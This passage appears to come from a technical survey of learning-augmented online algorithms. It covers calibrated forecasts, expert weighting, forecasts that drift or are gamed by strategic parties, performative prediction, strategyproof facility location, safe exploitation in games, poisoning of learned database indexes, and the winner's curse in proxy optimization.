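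Shen and colleagues exploit the weakness of Sun and colleagues' rule when ranges are wide. In their construction, 70% of seasons might last 40 days and the other 30% last 250. Any range with more than 70% coverage has to include both lengths, so the rule falls back to the baseline, with an average ratio of 1.3. A probability can still be informative here, but the theorem guarantees an improvement only if the predictor is accurate. With no calibration error, the predictor's mean squared error has to be below 0.0225, while a predictor that always gave 30% would have an error of 0.21.

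Shen and colleagues compared the methods on records from New York's Citi Bike scheme, where a rider can pay by the minute or buy a day pass. The predictors used details such as the start time, starting place and rider's age. When a small neural network made the forecasts, the calibrated rule had the lowest average ratio over a range of break-even points, ahead of the baseline, the range-based rule and an older rule that used yes-or-no forecasts. Because the records are anonymous, the test had to treat each ride as a separate decision, even though a real pass covers a whole day.

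### Calibrated on average, wrong in the case at hand

A predictor that always forecasts the long-run frequency is perfectly calibrated but gives the skier no information specific to this season. A useful predictor must also distinguish one case from another.

In a second test, Shen and colleagues trained a model on 110,204 hospital admissions to estimate which patients had sepsis, a condition in which every hour of delay in treatment raises mortality. They then used it to decide the order in which to treat 100 patients, comparing two ways of calibrating its estimates. One sorted patients into two groups, with a calibrated probability for each, and ordered them at random within a group. The other used many probability levels and consistently produced schedules with lower delay costs.

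Averages can also hide differences between groups. For example, a predictor might give a 90% chance of a long season at two equally common resorts, when the season is always long at the first and long 80% of the time at the second. The forecasts are calibrated overall, so the skier buys on day 34 at both. Under the worst-day assumption, the ratio is 1.33 at the first resort, where buying at once would give 1, and 1.87 at the second, where ignoring the forecast would give 1.8. A range with 90% coverage can hide the same difference. Checking calibration separately for each group that matters can reveal it, although small groups may have too few past cases for a reliable check.

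The size of a predictor's errors also matters. Gupta, Panigrahi and colleagues point out in *Augmenting Online Algorithms with ε-Accurate Predictions* that a predictor can be right nearly every time and still have a very large total error if its rare mistakes are enormous. Another predictor may never be exactly right but always be close.

A small prediction error doesn't guarantee a good decision either, as line search showed. In *A Regression Approach to Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms*, Anand, Ge and colleagues (2022) therefore argue against training predictors with standard measures of error. In their example, a data centre assigns users' jobs to machines and wants to keep the busiest machine's load low. A user who submits a few small jobs barely affects that load, so predicting those jobs accurately is of little use. Anand and colleagues instead train the predictor on a loss that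 tracks the competitive ratio. The number of past cases needed to reach a ratio of $1+\varepsilon$ grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$.

### Weighting experts by their record

Someone who makes the same kind of decision many times can learn $\lambda$ from results, without relying on the predictor's own confidence. For example, a firm that rents or buys equipment for a long series of projects can list $N$ candidate values of $\lambda$ and treat each one as an *expert* that recommends a purchase day. After each project, the firm can work out what every expert's recommendation would have cost, including those it did not follow.

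The standard method is *multiplicative weights*. Every expert starts with a weight of 1. For each project, the firm follows expert $i$ with probability $p_i$, and once it knows the losses $\ell_i$, each between 0 and 1, it updates the weights:

$$p_i=\frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j},\qquad w_i\leftarrow w_i\,e^{-\gamma \ell_i}.$$

The learning rate $\gamma$ sets how quickly a bad result reduces an expert's weight. *Regret* is the firm's expected total loss minus the total loss of the single best expert in hindsight. After $T$ projects it is at most

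$$\frac{\ln N}{\gamma}+\frac{\gamma T}{8}.$$

The first term is the cost of learning too slowly and the second is the cost of overreacting to single results. With $\gamma=\sqrt{8\ln N/T}$ they are equal, and the regret is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac T2\ln N}.$$

The proof compares two limits on the sum of the weights. The sum shrinks nearly as fast as the firm's losses accumulate, but it can never fall below the weight of the best expert, so the firm's losses cannot greatly exceed that expert's. This holds however the losses arise, as long as they do not depend on the firm's random draw for that project.

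With two experts and 1,000 projects, the bound is about 18.6 in total, or 0.019 per project. With 100 experts it is only 48. Over 10,000 projects with two experts it rises to 59, or 0.006 per project, so the extra loss per project from not knowing the best expert beforehand gradually becomes negligible.

Khodak, Balcan and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Predictions for Algorithms with Predictions*, use this kind of method to tune $\lambda$ for job scheduling, and to learn $\lambda$ and the forecast together for ski rental. The true cost is often hard to optimise, so they learn from an upper bound on it that the decision-maker can calculate after each round. Apart from logarithmic factors, the regret again grows with the square root of the number of rounds. But this regret is measured against the setting with the lowest upper bound, which may not have the lowest actual cost.

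### What the regret bound leaves out

The bound of 18.6 holds for losses between 0 and 1. If losses can reach $M$, the bound is $M$ times as large. Suppose the firm's experts are $\lambda=1/100$ and $\lambda=1$, and it measures each loss as the overpayment divided by the optimum. The first expert can lose 100 on one project, so the bound becomes 1,860, or 1.86 per project. A firm that ignored every forecast would lose at most 1 per project. If the most trusting expert is instead $\lambda=1/3$, no loss exceeds 3 and the bound is 56, or 0.056 per project. A firm therefore needs to hedge each expert before it can usefully learn which one to follow. Sun and colleagues instead keep losses finite by assuming a maximum season length.

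The bound also treats each round as a fresh start, which is wrong for a cache. An algorithm that switches from one forecast to another inherits a cache full of pages chosen for the old forecast, and replacing them may cost up to $k$ misses. Eliáš, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *Learning-Augmented Algorithms with Explicit Predictors*, include this in the learning problem. Their method starts from a pool of $\ell$ possible request sequences, perhaps summaries of past days. It counts a loss of 1 for every request predicted wrongly and $k$ for every change of forecast, and it weights the sequences accordingly. The expected number of misses is at most

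$$\mathrm{OPT}+\left(5+\frac6k\right)\mu+(2k+1)\ln \ell,$$

where $\mu$ is the number of requests on which the best sequence in the pool differs from the real one. For a cache of 100 pages, a pool of ten sequences and 50 differences, this is about 716 more misses than the optimum, however long the real sequence is. An earlier method had a bound that grew with the square root of the sequence's length.

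Mistakes made while learning can also do less harm if they happen before much is at stake. Eliáš and colleagues give the example of a city where traffic differs between holidays and working days. A routing system can tell the two apart early in the morning, when the roads are quiet and a poor route delays few people.

Finally, regret compares the learner only with its own pool. If both experts lose 0.6 per project, a firm with the smallest possible regret also loses 0.6. In the caching bound, a poor pool means a large $\mu$. If the best sequence in the pool is wrong about 50,000 requests, the bound allows more than 250,000 extra misses. The usual precaution is to include the baseline in the pool. Eliáš and colleagues also show how to combine their method with a worst-case guarantee of order $\log k$, which increases the other terms by a constant factor.

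### A forecast that stops working

Suppose the firm above makes 1,000 decisions, each with a forecast of a long project. The first 900 forecasts are right. Then conditions change, perhaps because clients start cancelling early, and the last 100 are wrong. The firm considers only $\lambda=1/3$ and $\lambda=1$. When the forecast is right, it overpays by a third of the optimum with $\lambda=1/3$ and by the whole optimum with $\lambda=1$. When the forecast is wrong, suppose the project ends on the day the firm would buy with $\lambda=1/3$. The firm then overpays by three times the optimum with $\lambda=1/3$ and by nothing with $\lambda=1$, since it would still be renting.

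The table shows the total overpayments, in multiples of the optimum. The weighting rule uses the learning rate for 1,000 rounds. The last rule starts with $\lambda=1/3$ and then follows whichever setting did better over the previous 20 projects.

| Rule | First 900 projects | Last 100 projects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed $\lambda=1/3$ | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| Fixed $\lambda=1$ | 900 | 0 | 900 |
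| Expert weighting on the whole record | 328 | 300 | 628 |
| Best record over the last 20 projects | 300 | 12 | 312 |

The weighting rule's regret is 28, well within the bound of 56. But the best single expert over all 1,000 projects is $\lambda=1/3$, so keeping regret low means staying with that expert through the failures. After 900 successes, the weighting rule would need about 200 consecutive failures to change its preference. A firm that estimated accuracy from the whole record would be just as slow to change. After 100 failures in a row, its estimate would still be 90%, and $\lambda=1/3$ is the recommended choice at that accuracy.

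The rule with a short memory switches after four failures. Shrinking every old loss by 5% after each project, instead of dropping it after 20, gives the same result here.

A short memory does worse when conditions are stable. Suppose the forecasts are right 90% of the time and the errors fall at random. A run of 20 projects then contains four or more errors about 13% of the time, and the firm abandons a forecast it should have kept. Each decision made without the forecast adds 0.3 to the firm's costs on average, or about 36 in total over 900 projects. With a memory of 100 projects, false alarms occur less than 1% of the time, but a switch after a perfect record takes 19 failures instead of four. The best length depends on how often conditions change, which the firm usually doesn't know. The fixed limit on $\lambda$ therefore matters, because it caps each loss at 3 while the firm is still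 working out that something is wrong.

Sun and colleagues tested learning with a predictor whose accuracy changes. They simulated 3,000 ski seasons of one to eight days, in which skis cost 2 to buy. Ten exact forecasts alternated with ten very noisy ones, and every forecast came with a 90% range. One learner ignored the ranges, while another ran a separate weighting procedure for each group of similar ranges, so it could trust some forecasts more than others. A rule designed for the worst distribution consistent with the range did best at first, but the learner that used the ranges gradually overtook it. The learner that ignored them eventually came close to the worst-case rule and hardly improved further.

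This supports using the predictor's own uncertainty when it is informative. In the simulation, though, each range had the right width, so a user could tell in advance whether a forecast was noisy. The firm could not tell this from its predictor.

### Whether to probe the predictor

*Probing* means sampling a predictor's output to estimate how often it is right, then adjusting trust accordingly. If the error rate is stable, a fairly small sample is enough. After 100 forecasts from a predictor that is right 90% of the time, the estimate will usually lie between 84% and 96%. Under the worst-day assumption, a skier who sets $\lambda$ from either extreme has an average ratio of 1.62 or 1.67, compared with 1.6 for a skier who knows the true rate.

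Gupta and colleagues show that probing can make even a poor predictor useful. In their version of caching, each recommendation is the best page to evict with probability $\varepsilon$, and a random page otherwise. Following every recommendation gives a competitive ratio of order $1/\varepsilon$. But the best page tends to be recommended repeatedly, while any particular wrong page is seldom recommended twice. During an exploratory period, their algorithm collects recommendations and evicts a page once it has been recommended twice, using random marking for the other evictions. It then concentrates on the pages that were recommended at least once. This lowers the ratio to order $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, and they prove that no algorithm can do better in general.

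The algorithm doesn't need to know $\varepsilon$. It starts with a guess and squares it, from 1/2 to 1/4 to 1/16, whenever the guess proves too high. This is difficult to detect because the algorithm can only infer it from having more misses than it should.

Dallot and colleagues object that such methods assume wrong forecasts are random and the error rate stays fixed. A predictor may instead mislabel the same kind of case every time. If its accuracy changes halfway through, what the algorithm learned in the exploratory period no longer applies. Somebody may even build a good record deliberately, planning to exploit the resulting trust.

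They ask instead for a guarantee on every stretch of time. An algorithm is *anytime $c$-competitive* if there is a constant $d$ such that, for every interval of requests,

$$\text{cost in the interval}\le c\cdot(\text{optimal cost in the interval})+d,$$

where the optimum starts from the algorithm's own position at the beginning of the interval. An ordinary guarantee is weaker. An algorithm could match the optimum for 900 requests, pay three times as much for the next 100, and still be within 1.2 times the optimum overall if the requests are equally expensive. Under the anytime definition, early success earns no credit towards later losses.

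The constant $d$ limits how useful this guarantee is in practice. The caching method's allowance of 200 extra misses for 100 pages now applies to every interval, so the guarantee is weak for intervals with only a few hundred misses.

The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Dallot and colleagues keep probing out of the algorithm but allow a separate monitor to estimate accuracy and change the trust parameter while the system runs. Their formulas give the guarantee for each setting at each error rate. This division seems sensible when nobody knows how stable the predictor is. A monitor can gain a lot by adjusting trust within fixed limits, and if it reacts too slowly, the guarantee for the highest trust setting it is allowed to choose still holds. Gupta and colleagues' approach makes more sense for a predictor with a low but steady success rate, since a system using ordinary caution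 would lose most of the predictor's value.

### Testing a hedged system before use

The following procedure checks the assumptions that the guarantees depend on. Before running the tests, the team should decide what results would be acceptable.

1. Check the stated confidence on past cases that played no part in training. Of 1,000 forecasts with a confidence of 90%, between about 880 and 920 should be right. Repeat the check for each important group of cases, and for ranges count how often they contain the truth.

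2. Run the system with several patterns of error and compare it with both the baseline and blind trust. Include exact forecasts, forecasts slightly too high and slightly too low, and a few enormous errors. Then keep the total error the same and concentrate it on one item or one period. Line search and caching both showed that the pattern can matter more than the total.

3. Replay the records in their original order, because shuffling them hides any drift. Then insert a sudden change after a long reliable period, and measure how many decisions pass before trust falls and how much the system loses in the meantime. Zhao and colleagues' program for adding servers, trained on old traffic, is a typical case to imitate.

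4. Count how often the fallback takes over. If it almost always does, the forecast is adding little. If it never does, the test may have been too easy or the trigger too insensitive, so force a failure and confirm that the fallback works under a full load. In some systems the count is also an early warning. Guard, for example, never makes a random eviction if its forecasts are exact.

5. Add the costs that competitive ratios omit, such as computing the forecasts, collecting the outcomes and retraining the predictor. If a forecast saves 40 per decision on average and costs 50 to produce, the baseline is the better system.

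6. Check when the outcomes arrive. A monitor cannot react to errors that it learns about months later. In that case, Zhao and colleagues suggest using earlier indicators, fixed constraints or fallback rules that the operator can reverse.

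## When others exploit the trust

Suppose a ski shop supplies the skier's forecast and knows how long the season will really last. The shop wants to sell skis, so it announces a long season whenever a short one is coming. If skis cost 100 and $\lambda=1/2$, the most damaging case is a season of exactly 50 days. The skier buys on the last morning and, as in the earlier example, pays 2.98 times the optimum. This is just below the robustness bound of $1+1/\lambda=3$, which holds for any lie the shop tells. A skier with $\lambda=1/10$ would pay 10.9 times the optimum in a ten-day season.

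A business that rents out skis would tell the opposite lie. If it announces a short season and the snow lasts 1,000 days, the skier with $\lambda=1/2$ rents for 199 days before buying, and the skier with $\lambda=1/10$ rents for 999. The ratios are 2.99 and 10.99, almost the same as before, but the skiers waste 199 and 999 respectively, compared with 99 at either level of trust when the shop lies.

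### What the cap depends on

The cap holds even if the forecaster knows $\lambda$, knows the season and revises the forecast every morning. A skier with $\lambda=1/2$ who follows the latest forecast still buys between day 50 and day 200, and buying on any day in that range keeps the ratio below 3.

It requires that nobody changes the prices. *On multiagent online problems with predictions* (Istrate, Bonchiş and Bogdan, 2025) studies a version of ski rental in which other people set the price. Each member of a group rents equipment for 1 a day, but the group gets a permanent licence if its members' pledges on some day add up to $B$. Members cannot see one another's pledges, and they pay what they pledged if the purchase goes through. The price for each member is therefore whatever the others' pledges leave uncovered that day. If the others may behave in any way, no deterministic rule guarantees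 a ratio below $B+1$, which is 101 for a licence costing 100. Even a perfect forecast of how long the member will need the equipment doesn't lower this figure.

The guarantees of randomised rules also hold only if nobody can react to the random draw. Suppose a resort operator watches the skier and closes the lifts on the day of the purchase. This makes no difference to a skier following a deterministic rule, because the operator could have worked out the purchase day in advance. But Kumar and colleagues' randomised rule sometimes buys in the first few days, when closing the lifts does the most damage. If skis cost 100 and the rule ordinarily guarantees an average ratio of at most 3, the operator can raise that ratio to about 10.

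### Forecasts that get worse as trust grows

The earlier formula for choosing $\lambda$ assumed that the forecast is right with a fixed probability. That assumption fails here because the rental business lies when lying is profitable. Suppose a 1,000-day season is coming, and a lie would cost the business 200 in lost reputation. A skier with $\lambda=1/2$ rents for 49 days after an honest forecast and 199 after a false one. The lie would bring in only 150 more, so the business tells the truth. A skier with $\lambda=1/10$ rents for 9 days after an honest forecast and 999 after a false one. The lie would bring in 990 more, so the business lies.

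Lying no longer benefits the forecaster when $\lambda$ is about 0.41 or more. A skier who sets $\lambda$ just above that level gets honest forecasts and pays about 1.4 times the optimum, compared with 11 times for the more trusting skier.

So a track record can mislead even if every entry in it is true. A skier who uses $\lambda=1/2$ for years sees only honest forecasts and may conclude that $\lambda=1/10$ would be better, but the business would start lying as soon as the skier switched. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat forecast error in such settings as part of an equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour. To choose $\lambda$, the skier needs to know both how often the forecasts have been right and what the forecaster gains from a lie at each level of trust.

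### Forecasters who compete for influence

Some forecasters have no stake in the decision but want influence. The website FiveThirtyEight combined election polls, gave more weight to pollsters with good records, and published its ratings, so a pollster with a low rating could lose business. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) studies what happens to expert weighting when experts choose their reports to maximise their own weight.

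The answer depends on how the learner scores them. Suppose an expert believes that an event has probability $b$ but reports $p$, and the learner charges the distance between the report and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. The expert then expects a loss of

$$b(1-p)+(1-b)p=b+(1-2b)p.$$

This is a straight line in $p$, so the best report is always 0 or 1. An expert who believes the event has a 49% chance reports 0. If a second expert is certain that it will happen, the two experts' average belief is about 75%, but the learner receives one report of 0 and one of 1 and has to break a tie.

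If the learner penalises the squared distance instead, the expected loss is lowest at $p=b$. A scoring rule with this property is called *proper*. Sometimes, though, the learner's goal is to minimise absolute distance. For that case, Roughgarden and Schrijvers update the weights by a proper rule but still judge the learner by absolute loss. Their best randomised algorithm loses at most 2.62 times as much as the best expert in the long run, and their best deterministic one at most about 3.41 times as much. With honest experts, ordinary randomised weighting brings the ratio down to 1. They prove that with selfish experts and absolute loss, no algorithm satisfying some mild technical conditions can make the regret per round approach zero, whether or not it induces honest reports.

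Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, object that an expert's influence depends on its share of the total weight, and that even squared loss can reward lying when experts care about that share. Suppose nine of ten equally weighted experts report 0, and the tenth believes the probability is 50%. If the event happens, the nine lose a lot of weight and the tenth's share jumps, so the tenth gains more from being accurate in that case. Under a common version of multiplicative weights with a learning rate of one half, its best report is about 62%, though this lie raises its expected share only from 12.57% to 12.66%.

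Freeman and colleagues remove the incentive by treating each expert's share $\pi_i$ as a stake in a bet against the others:

$$\pi_i\leftarrow\pi_i\Big(1-\eta\big(\ell_i-\textstyle\sum_j\pi_j\ell_j\big)\Big).$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and an expert's share grows only if its loss is below the weighted average. The shares always add up to 1, so they don't need the rescaling that gave experts a reason to lie. With a proper loss, an expert who cares about the next round does best by reporting honestly. The regret after $T$ rounds with $K$ experts is at most $2\sqrt{T\ln K}$. For two experts and 1,000 rounds this is about 53, compared with 18.6 for ordinary weighting of honest experts.

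They tested the rule on FiveThirtyEight's forecasting game for American football, which covered 267 games a season. Roughly 15,000 people took part each season, and the test used random groups drawn from those who forecast every game (302 in the first season and 375 in the second). The truthful rule had almost the same regret as the version of multiplicative weights that rewards lying. Both did worse than Hedge, a version with better guarantees for squared loss. But every algorithm received the same reports, so the test measured how much performance is lost by using a truthful rule, without measuring any benefit from more honest reports.

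An expert may also plan beyond the next round. *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (Sadeghi and Fazel, 2023) cites an earlier result that ordinary exponential weighting with squared losses keeps such an expert's reports within about $1/\sqrt T$ of its beliefs, where $T$ is the number of rounds. For 10,000 rounds that is on the order of one percentage point, so lying to gain influence may matter little in practice if the scoring rule is proper.

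Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025), in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, use a lottery to get exact honesty from experts. For each past round, their algorithm picks one expert at random and may give that expert a penalty point, with a probability that rises with the expert's loss in that round. It follows the expert with the fewest points and redraws all the lotteries before the next decision. Each report can affect only the expert's own chance of getting a single point, and honesty minimises that chance. The proof assumes that experts regard the rounds as independent. Regret grows like $\sqrt{TK}$, which for 100 experts is roughly five times the usual $\sqrt{T\ln K}$.

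### A good record built for one lie

These experts all want only to be chosen. A forecaster who wants to cause one large loss would report honestly until trusted and then lie, and a truthful algorithm does not protect against this.

Suppose that for each of 999 projects a firm can buy equipment for 100 or rent it for 1 a day, and a forecaster correctly predicts that every project will be long. With $\lambda=1/3$ the firm buys on day 34 and pays 133 per project. Without the forecasts it would have paid 199, so it saves about 66,000 in total. For the next project, the equipment costs 100,000 to buy or 1,000 a day to rent. The forecaster again predicts a long project, but this one ends on day 34. The firm pays 133,000, when renting would have cost 34,000. That is 3.9 times as much, within the cap of 4, but the loss of 99,000 is more than the forecasts had saved on all the earlier projects.

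Choosing $\lambda=1/2$ would not have helped, because a false forecast of a long project always wastes almost the full purchase price. The firm can instead limit how much it risks. It keeps an account that starts with a small allowance and adds what the forecaster has saved it so far, and it acts on a forecast of a long project only if the equipment costs less than the balance. The firm can then lose at most that allowance compared with ignoring the forecasts, however patient the forecaster is. The drawback is that it also ignores honest forecasts about its largest projects. Here, an honest forecast would have saved it another 66,000.

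### People who respond to being forecast

The subject of a forecast often has a reason to influence it. In *strategic classification*, people change their data to get a better decision. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) gives the usual model, in which a person with features $x$ presents the features $x'$ that maximise

$$h(x')-c(x,x').$$

Here $h$ is the classifier's output, $+1$ for approval and $-1$ for rejection, and $c$ is the cost of the change. Approval is therefore worth 2 more than rejection.

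Suppose a bank approves loans for anyone with a credit score of at least 600. A loan is worth 2 to each applicant, and raising a score by one point costs 0.04 without making the borrower any more likely to repay. Anyone with a score above 550 then gains by raising it to 600. If the bank anticipates this and raises the bar to 650, loans go only to people whose real score is at least 600. But a good borrower with a score of 610 must now spend 1.6 to get a loan that previously required no extra spending. The bank must also know how much applicants spend to raise their scores, and if some can do it for half as much as others, no single bar separates the borrowers correctly.

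The model assumes that applicants calculate their best response exactly. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) tries to replace this with a more realistic assumption. The model also usually assumes that the bank leads by moving first, but *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021) finds that who leads depends on how the bank updates its rule. A proactive bank lets applicants adapt to its rule before changing it, while a reactive bank keeps adjusting to what applicants do, which can make them the leaders.

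Nobody has to cheat for a forecast to change its subject. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. If a bank expects a borrower to default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, default becomes more likely. Write $\mathcal D(\theta)$ for the distribution of cases that results when the bank uses a model with parameters $\theta$, and $\ell$ for the loss. A model is *stable* if it is the best model for the data that it produces itself:

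$$\theta_{PS}=\arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{Z\sim\mathcal D(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

The *performative optimum* is the model with the lowest loss after its own influence is taken into account:

$$\theta_{PO}=\arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{Z\sim\mathcal D(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

In the first formula the data stay fixed while the bank compares models, and in the second they change with the model.

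Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and their example also works for loans. Suppose 70% of a group of risky borrowers default if the bank predicts 50%, and each additional percentage point in the prediction raises the default rate by 0.2 points. If the bank first predicts 50%, then 70% default, and the bank retrains its model to predict 70%. The default rate then rises to 74%, and the bank retrains again.

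| Predicted default rate | Resulting default rate | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 0.2500 |
| 70% | 74% | 0.1940 |
| 74% | 74.8% | 0.1886 |
| 75% (stable) | 75% | 0.1875 |
| 83.3% (optimum) | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

Retraining converges to a prediction of 75%, which comes true. The prediction that minimizes squared error overstates the risk. Its error is lower because it raises the default rate, which makes individual borrowers more predictable. The bank improves its score partly by driving more people into default, so lower error is a poor goal here if the borrowers' welfare matters.

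Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining reaches a stable point if the loss is well behaved and the data don't react too strongly to the model. Traffic can react too strongly. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an app that sends drivers leaving a concert down a small road, which then becomes congested. Suppose the main road always takes 30 minutes, and the small road takes 10 minutes plus 4 for every 100 cars. If the app sends all 1,000 drivers down whichever road was faster the night before, the small road takes 50 minutes one night and 10 the next, and the forecasts never settle.

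The bank can verify a stable point fairly easily by retraining once and seeing whether the model changes. Finding the optimum usually requires learning how people would react to many different models. But stability alone guarantees very little. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases in which the only stable model has the highest performative loss of any model.

Accuracy can also be the wrong test of a performative forecast, which influences the outcome it predicts. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe American school districts that predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate, in order to help them. If the help works, many of the forecasts turn out to be false. A system that lowered its trust after each such error would eventually abandon a predictor that had helped pupils graduate.

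### Rules that nobody can gain by gaming

A designer can choose a *strategyproof* rule, under which nobody gains by lying, instead of trying to predict how people will lie. Suppose a town wants to build a clinic on a long street so that the longest walk to it is as short as possible. Three residents live at 0, 30 and 100 metres, so the best site is at 50. If the town asks for addresses and builds halfway between the two extremes, the resident at 100 can claim to live at 200 and have the clinic built at 100. Strategyproof rules prevent this, but without a forecast, even the best deterministic one can make the longest walk twice as long as necessary.

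*Learning-Augmented Mechanism Design* (Agrawal, Balkanski and colleagues, 2022) adds a forecast of the best site. The town builds at the forecast site, or at the nearest reported address if the forecast lies beyond all of them. If the forecast is 50, the resident at 100 gains nothing by claiming 200. If the forecast is 500, the town builds at 100, and the longest walk is 100 metres instead of 50. The rule has a consistency of 1 and a robustness of 2, the same worst case as without a forecast.

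Trusting the forecast does not weaken the worst-case guarantee here, because the factor of 2 came from the need to prevent lies, and residents cannot move the forecast site by exaggerating. *Strategyproof Facility Location with Prediction* (2025) proves that this is the only deterministic strategyproof rule with a consistency below 2 and any finite robustness. *Randomized Strategic Facility Location with Predictions* (2024) shows that a randomised rule with perfect consistency cannot have a robustness below 2 either, even with a forecast of every resident's address.

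On a map instead of a street, trusting the prediction does weaken the worst-case guarantee. Applying the same rule separately to the north–south and east–west positions keeps consistency at 1, but robustness worsens from 2 to $1+\sqrt2\approx2.41$. Agrawal and colleagues prove that any deterministic strategyproof rule that treats residents alike and has consistency below 2 must have robustness of at least $1+\sqrt2$.

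If the town wants to minimise the average distance instead, it can treat the forecast as a block of extra votes and take the median in each direction. With no extra votes, consistency and robustness are both 1.41. Adding half as many extra votes as there are residents improves consistency to 1.05 but worsens robustness to 3.16. No rule of this kind achieves a better pair.

The argument holds only if residents cannot influence the forecast. If the town had trained its predictor on an earlier survey, the resident at 100 could have lied in that survey and moved the forecast to 100. The longest walk would still be at most twice the optimum, but residents could again benefit from lying.

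### Exploiting an opponent's habits

In a game, a model of the opponent is also a forecast, and acting on it gives the opponent a chance to exploit the player. Suppose a player of rock-paper-scissors believes that the opponent always plays rock. Playing paper every time wins every game if the belief is right, but loses every game if the opponent switches to scissors. Choosing among the three moves at random with equal probability breaks even on average against any opponent.

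In 2007, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling proposed a compromise for poker called the *restricted Nash response*. The player assumes that the opponent follows the model with probability $p$ and otherwise plays as well as possible against the player's strategy. A larger $p$ means more trust, the reverse of $\lambda$. *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria and Robust Best-Responses Using Sampling* (2014) describes the response as giving the best possible trade-off at each level of confidence. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025), which applies the idea to large games, explains how to compute the response by adding a coin toss to the start of the game. Only the opponent sees the result, which decides whether the opponent must follow the model. The equilibrium of this enlarged game contains the response.

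For an opponent who supposedly always plays rock, with 1 point for each win, the calculation gives three strategies.

| Confidence $p$ | Rock, paper, scissors | Average gain if the model is right | Worst average loss if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Above 2/3 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |

The middle strategy gets two thirds of the possible gain with one third of the exposure, so getting the last third of the gain adds the other two thirds of the exposure. In general, if the gain is $G$ and the exposure is $E$, then $pG-(1-p)E$ cannot be negative, because the player could have chosen the equilibrium strategy. The exposure is therefore at most $pG/(1-p)$, which equals the gain when $p=1/2$.

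Measured exposure can be far smaller. *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (2021) tests a version that looks only a limited number of moves ahead in Leduc hold'em, a very small form of poker. The opponents were strategies only partly trained by a standard method. At $p=1/2$, the exposure rarely reached a tenth of the gain. But against nearly perfect opponents, exposure could exceed the gain, since there was little left to win. The limited look-ahead also weakened the protection in some cases, and at $p=0.1$ the exposure was sometimes higher than with the full method.

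These tests assume that the model of the opponent is given. But an opponent may play badly for a while to plant a false model, just as the firm's forecaster built up a good record. Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm studied *safe* exploitation, which means exploiting an opponent without falling below the average result that equilibrium play guarantees. As with the firm's account, the player risks only what the opponent has already given away through mistakes, so on average a trap can't win back more than the opponent lost by setting it.

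Winnings from lucky cards don't count towards this account, because even a perfect opponent loses some hands by chance. A player who gambled those winnings would have nothing to offset their own unlucky hands, and would lose on average. The opponent must also make mistakes that lose even against equilibrium play, such as folding an unbeatable hand in poker. Rock-paper-scissors has no such mistakes, because playing each move with equal probability breaks even against any strategy, so the player never has anything to risk.

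### Poisoned training data

An attacker who cannot change a forecast directly may still be able to add to the data used to make it. In databases, a *learned index* predicts where a record sits in a sorted file, then searches nearby to correct any error. *The Price of Tailoring the Index to Your Data* (2020), the first study of poisoning such indexes, found that adding misleading entries before the index was built increased the errors of some of its component models by a factor of up to 3,000.

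The effect on speed is much smaller. A binary search halves the remaining range at every step, so making the range 3,000 times as large adds only about 12 steps. *Poisoning Learned Index Structures* (2026) measured the effect on ALEX, an index that can be updated while in use. With entries added before construction, lookups took between 0.855 and 1.029 times as long as usual, a slowdown of about 3% at worst. Attacks on the running index slowed it by a factor of up to 2.8. Other designs may be more vulnerable, since *Poisoning Attacks on the PGM-index* (2026) reports that its poisoning before construction consistently did more damage than earlier attacks on ALEX's insertion method.

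A fallback can limit the harm here too. If the index searches the whole file whenever the prediction fails, a lookup among a billion records takes about 30 steps in addition to those wasted on the failed prediction, however badly an attacker has corrupted the model.

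## What optimising a proxy does to its errors

As the earlier example of the firm's designs showed, choosing the top score also selects for the predictor's errors. To measure this effect, write the score of each design as

$$M=G+\xi,$$

where $G$ is the design's true value and $\xi$ is the predictor's error. The winner's score is too high on average, even if the errors average zero over all the designs. Economists call this the *winner's curse*, after auctions in which the bidders all estimate the value of the same item. The highest bid tends to come from whoever overestimated the most, so the winner overpays.

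### How much of a winning score is error

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the simplest case, in which $G$ and $\xi$ are independent and normally distributed. If both average zero, then a design with score $m$ has an expected true value of

$$\mathbb E[G\mid M=m]=m\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Var}(\xi)}.$$

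If the two variances are equal, half of any winning score is error. The table shows the averages when both variances are 1.

| Designs scored | Winning score | True value of the winner | True value of the best design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The gap between the winner's score and its true value widens as the firm searches more designs, from 1.09 for ten to 2.29 for a thousand. But the winner's true value also rises, so the search is still worthwhile. The firm always gets about 71% of the value it would have got with a perfect predictor.

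Halving every score would correct the firm's expectations without changing its choice, because the order stays the same. The correction can change the choice if the predictor is less certain about some designs than others. Suppose one design scores 3 with an error variance of 4, and another scores 2 with an error variance of 0.25. Their expected true values are 0.6 and 1.6, so the firm should build the one with the lower score.

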